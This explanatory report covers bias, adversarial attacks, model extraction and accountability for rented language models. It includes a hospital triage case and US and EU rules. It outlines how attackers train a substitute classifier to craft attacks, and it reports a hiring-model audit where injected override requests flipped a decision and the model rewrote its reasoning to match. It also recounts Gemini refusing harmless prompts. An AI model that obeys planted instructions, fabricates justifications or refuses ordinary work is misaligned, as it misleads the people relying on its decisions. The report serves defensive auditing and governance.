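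Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, defended the original aim, saying that Gemini has users all over the world and that someone who asks for football players may want to see a range of people. He said the feature failed because Google had tuned it to show a range without allowing for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and because the model had become far more cautious than intended and refused harmless prompts.

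Varying the football players' appearance was sensible because the request left it open. When asked for a white veterinarian or a historical soldier, Gemini should have followed the description or the historical record. Testing open, specific and historical requests separately would probably have caught both mistakes, whereas measuring only the variety of the pictures would have rewarded the first.

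### The US rules on "unbiased AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies should apply the order when they buy language models. The "truth-seeking" principle requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

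The order opposes "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), as quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The budget office's memo leaves "such as DEI" out of its version of the sentence, so a vendor that reads only the memo would see a more even-handed rule than the one the president signed.

The memo relies more on documents than on tests. Agencies must ask for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for the results of bias evaluations and details of any changes made to comply with foreign regulation, which could include the EU's rules on training data. They should avoid demanding secrets such as model weights. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

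Agencies have since written the principles into contracts in different ways. According to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026), the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, proposed a clause in March 2026 banning "partisan or ideological judgments". After industry criticism, the GSA dropped that ban and most references to unbiased AI principles, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Vendors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, and have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias.

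The Pentagon kept closer to the original wording. Its guidance of 20 October 2026 provides contract templates based on the two principles and calls compliance mandatory. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, a contractor has 15 business days to respond to written notice of an AI answer that may break the rules.

A good argument for such rules is that a government serves people of every party, and its officials shouldn't unknowingly rely on a slanted tool. Because the neutrality rule exempts judgments that users can see, it is partly a demand for openness, which is easier to meet than perfect balance. The memo also lets agencies adapt the rule to the task. It says truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

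The weakness is that the government decides what counts as ideological. The GSA's clause lets the agency test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and suspend a model at any time. A vendor can't know in advance what would fail such a test, and may avoid accurate answers that officials dislike. The order adds to that worry by naming one side's ideas as its example of dogma. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice.

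An agency could make the neutrality rule more predictable by publishing the test it uses. The budget office suggests pairs of prompts on political topics, similar to paired CVs. A tester could ask for the best arguments for raising a tax and for cutting it, then compare how often the model refuses, how long its answers are and how many warnings it adds. This works for questions about values, but for a factual question, such as who won an election, the tester should check the answer against the record, even if one side likes it less.

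## Combine the protections and assign the work

A company that audits a model for bias may send it thousands of nearly identical prompts. To the model's provider, this can look like a rival collecting training data. If the provider responds by quietly weakening the model's answers, the company will audit a different model from the one it will use. The threats also affect one another, and no single organisation can deal with all of them. The developer controls the model, the company that deploys it controls what the model can access, and neither can observe everything the other does.

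### How one attack prepares another

In 2017, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues showed that an attacker can use a copy of a classifier to prepare attacks on the original. *Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) describes the method. The attacker collects some typical inputs for the target, has the target label them, and trains a substitute on the labels. The attacker then uses the substitute to generate new inputs close to the boundary between classes, and has the target label those too. Once the substitute's labels closely match the target's, the attacker calculates adversarial examples on the substitute and sends them to the target.

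The provider's logs contain only the labelling queries and the finished attack, because the attacker searches for it on their own computer. A copy of a large language model probably helps attackers less, since they can already practise on open-weight models. A copy would help most where no similar open model exists, as with a bank's fraud score or the classifier that screens a chatbot's answers.

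Ordinary customisation can also weaken a model's defences. Wang and Luan report that fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to play characters lowered its average score on three safety benchmarks from 95.1 to 83.3 and its score for resisting jailbreaks from 78.8 to 73.3. A fine-tuning method designed to preserve safety kept the safety average at 93.6, with slightly worse role-play. Fine-tuning a model to reduce bias could cause a similar loss, so a company that does this should repeat its jailbreak tests afterwards.

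### One fault in many products

Many companies build on the same few models, so a person whom one product treats wrongly may meet the same error elsewhere. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenisation and measure it for k decision-makers as

H = share of people whom all k fail / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k)

where f₁ to f_k are their individual failure rates. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of applicants. If their errors are independent, all three reject 0.8 per cent. If they use the same model in the same way, all three reject 20 per cent, and H is 25. Each employer's own error rate is the same in both cases, so none of them could find the problem by auditing only itself.

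In tests on three fairness datasets, Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike. To their surprise, sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. Outcomes were more alike when developers trained only a simple final layer on the shared model than when they fine-tuned the model itself. A company that rents a chat model and writes only a prompt changes it even less, so its errors may resemble those of other customers, though this is an inference from experiments on older models.

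*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found the effect in real data from pymetrics, a vendor whose game-based tests screen applicants for many employers. More applicants were rejected from every position they applied for than the positions' separate rejection rates would predict. The same kind of prediction was accurate for a comparison set of CVs sent to employers that probably had few vendors in common. This suggests that the shared vendor matters, although these systems were not foundation models.

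*Monocultural Biases* (2026) argues that correlated biases in language models make some groups more likely than others to be rejected everywhere. It also cites a study in which every model tested rejected some of the same people.

Using a second provider's model as a check helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third for random choices. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies.

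*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations are weaker evidence of a shared fault than they appear, because the models' errors are measured against the same outcomes. Even two forecasters who give every event a 50 per cent chance will have perfectly correlated errors. A company that uses a second model as a check should count how often both fail on its own cases. If each model misses 5 per cent of urgent messages, both will miss 0.25 per cent if their errors are independent, but 2.5 per cent if half of each model's misses are shared.

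Sharing a model also helps security, because a developer that fixes a weakness can protect every hosted product at once. Companies that run their own copies of an open-weight model have to install the fix themselves.

### Protections that work against one another

Adversarial training can make a model easier to copy. Khaled and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without it, then trained copies on the classifiers' answers. The table gives the accuracy of copies of a classifier for house numbers, using one of their stronger versions of adversarial training:

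| Queries | Copy of the ordinary model | Copy of the adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 57.2% | 65.4% |
| 25,000 | 71.7% | 76.3% |
| 50,000 | 84.3% | 85.7% |

The advantage nearly disappears with 50,000 queries, so adversarial training mainly helps a copier limited to fewer queries. The copies also inherited some of the original's resistance to adversarial examples. Wang and Luan cite this experiment to show that defences can interfere with one another, and suggest that many attacks exploit the same internal representations. The experiment didn't test that explanation. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, conjecture instead that an adversarially trained model gives similar inputs the same answer, so a copier needs fewer queries to learn its behaviour.

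Duddu and colleagues surveyed experiments on such side effects, mostly in classifiers:

| Protection | Purpose | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Resist adversarial inputs | Easier copying; larger gaps in accuracy between classes |
| Removing unusual training records | Remove poisoned data | Removes too many records of minorities, which worsens bias |
| Fairness constraints in training | Treat groups more equally | Adversarial inputs and poisoning work better |
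| Explanations of decisions | Reveal bias | Copying takes fewer queries; adversarial inputs are easier to find |
| Fingerprints based on adversarial examples | Identify copies | Work less well if the model resists such examples |

The same effects may not occur in a large language model, and their causes remain uncertain. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for testing these interactions, notes that no one has yet comprehensively evaluated the factors behind them. A developer that adds a protection should therefore rerun its tests for the other threats.

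Wang and Luan claim that a backdoor can weaken extraction, but the method they cite doesn't prevent copying. The provider alters its outputs so that any model trained on them acquires a hidden trigger. The copier still gets a working model with a planted fault, and the copy's users may suffer if someone else discovers the trigger.

### Who may inspect the reasoning?

OpenAI hides its models' reasoning traces partly to keep dangerous abilities from passing to models without safeguards. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to notice when an agent has stopped following orders. The objection has some merit because the Frontier Model Forum lists inspection of an agent's reasoning among the ways to detect prompt injection. Customers without the traces have to rely on the provider to inspect the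 reasoning.

Hidden reasoning is also hard to bill fairly. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) found that hidden tokens often outnumbered answer tokens by more than ten to one. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives the example of a benchmark run on OpenAI's o3 that cost $66,772. Hidden reasoning made up more than 60 per cent of the cost, so overstating it by 30 per cent would have added over $12,000. This calculation is hypothetical and isn't evidence that OpenAI overcharged anyone.

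A trusted auditor could check the reasoning without publishing it. *CoIn* (2025) describes an auditor that checks bills this way and detected inflated token counts in up to 94.7 per cent of cases. An auditor with access to the reasoning traces could also examine them after an incident. The traces are less useful for detecting bias, since the race or sex that changed a decision may not appear in them.

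The best compromise is to hide reasoning traces from ordinary accounts but not from everyone. A provider could give auditors supervised access, and could scan an agent's traces for signs of prompt injection and alert the customer. Customers would still have to trust the provider's alerts in day-to-day use.

### When honest customers trigger the defences

If a paired bias test sets off a distillation alarm and the provider alters the model's answers, the changes could make a fair model seem unreliable or remove details that would reveal a bias. Customers should therefore register large tests in advance, and providers should confirm in writing that they won't alter the answers.

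Stricter classifiers can introduce bias by refusing some groups' requests more often than others'. Anthropic measured an average refusal rate of 0.05 per cent on real traffic for its final classifier system, but the average doesn't show how refusals were distributed. In an extreme case, if speakers of one dialect sent 2 per cent of the requests and received all the refusals, their rate would be 2.5 per cent, or one request in 40. Filters can affect groups very unequally, as C4's blocklist did, so a developer should measure refusals of harmless requests separately by language, dialect and subject.

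### Give each task to whoever can do it

The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for AI agents among developers, deployers, tool providers, operators of outside services and users. Developers anticipate how others will use their models and train them to resist attacks. Deployers isolate the agent from other systems, limit its access, check its inputs and outputs, and keep logs. Users decide which permissions to grant, and broader permissions allow more damage.

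This division is sensible for agents, but it leaves out people who are affected by a model without using it. A job applicant or patient can't revoke a permission or switch to another product. The deployer has to protect them, because it chose the model and knows what decisions depend on it.

Control also determines who should deal with each threat. Only the developer can retrain a closed model or make its reasoning harder to extract. The deployer is better placed to test for bias in its own task and to stop a manipulated model from sending money. Users can report odd answers and refuse unnecessary permissions, but a deployer shouldn't expect them to recognise a hidden instruction. Developers and deployers should use contracts to divide the tasks that need both, such as investigating an incident with logs from each side.

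### A hospital rents a model for triage

Suppose a hospital rents a language model through an API to help sort emergency patients. A nurse enters the symptoms and vital signs, the software adds any referral letter, and the model suggests one of five levels of urgency. The hospital doesn't have the weights or the training data.

| Threat | The hospital can test | It must ask the provider | It can only contain |
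|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data bias | Paired records that differ only in income, ethnicity or language; missed urgent cases in each group | Known gaps in the data; test results by group; notice of model changes | Skews that nobody thought to test |
| Adversarial inputs | Letters with planted requests for priority; refusals of genuine emergencies | Attack success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, with the safeguards the hospital will receive | New attacks |
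| Extraction and leaks | Whether answers reveal the system prompt or other patients' records | Who can read stored prompts; what happens to an account flagged for distillation | Theft or leaks on the provider's side |

The hospital should first test for missed emergencies, using records of past patients who turned out to need urgent care. If the model misses none of 300, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To reach the same limit for patients who speak little English, the hospital needs 300 urgent cases from that group. If they made up 5 per cent of urgent patients, a random sample of 300 would include only about 15 of them.

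Paired records can then reveal unequal treatment. A model should usually give the same level to two patients who differ only in income. Age and sex can be medically relevant, so doctors have to decide which differences between those patients are justified.

A referral letter could include a request that the patient be seen first. Some such requests are legitimate medical advice, so the triage model has to weigh them against the symptoms. The hospital should check the model's explanations as well as its decisions. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring models, requests to override an assessment could come from the company's own staff or from a CV. One such request turned a rejection into a place on the shortlist, and the model rewrote its findings to match. Another left the decision unchanged but altered the reasons. A convincing explanation from the triage model is therefore weak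 evidence that it read the record correctly.

The audit recommends marking off the CV's text in the prompt, and the hospital could do the same with letters. But adaptive attacks defeated Spotlighting, a defence of this type, so marking the text shouldn't be the main protection.

The hospital should also test poisoning, overdose and chemical exposure cases, because a classifier that screens for weapons or self-harm might refuse them and delay treatment. It should test in the languages and dialects its patients speak.

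To contain the remaining errors, the hospital can have the nurse record her own level before she sees the model's. Fixed rules for dangerous vital signs can set a minimum level that the model can't lower. The model doesn't need permission to discharge patients, send messages or open other patients' files. Staff need a way to continue without the model if the provider suspends the account or the service fails. The contract should require human review before any suspension, because a hospital's steady stream of similar prompts could trigger a distillation alarm.

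When nearby hospitals rent the same model, a patient whose illness it underestimates at one hospital may go to another and have it underestimated again. No hospital can remove this risk alone. The hospitals could share anonymised reports of missed cases, and nurses' independent assessments would make a repeated error less likely.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a system, usually the company that develops it or sells it under its own name. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for the most powerful general-purpose models were already in force.

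| Article | Whom it binds | Main duties on these threats | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Use suitable, representative data; look for harmful biases and reduce them | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety law |
| 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Ensure accuracy, robustness and security, including against data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality | Same dates |
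| 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Carry out adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its infrastructure | 2 August 2025; the Commission has had power to enforce it since 2 August 2026 |

None of the three articles mentions distillation. The security duties in Articles 15 and 55 give a provider reasons to prevent model theft, but the ban on customers training a rival model on the model's answers comes from the provider's terms of use.

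The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so Articles 10 and 15 will apply to the hospital's system from December 2027, or possibly from August 2028 if the system counts as a medical device. The hospital may also legally be the provider, because under Article 25 anyone who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties. A hospital that builds its own triage tool on a rented chat model should settle whether it is the provider before it signs the contract, because a provider would need information about the training data that only the model's developer has.

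In the United States, state laws are the clearest rules that bind developers directly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and secure unreleased weights, and to report certain serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which sets similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

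Both laws target catastrophic harm, not unequal treatment of individual patients or applicants. The federal principles on "unbiased AI" apply to vendors only through government contracts. An American hospital therefore can't rely on these rules to make a developer test its model for bias in triage, and should write the tests it needs into its own contract with the developer.
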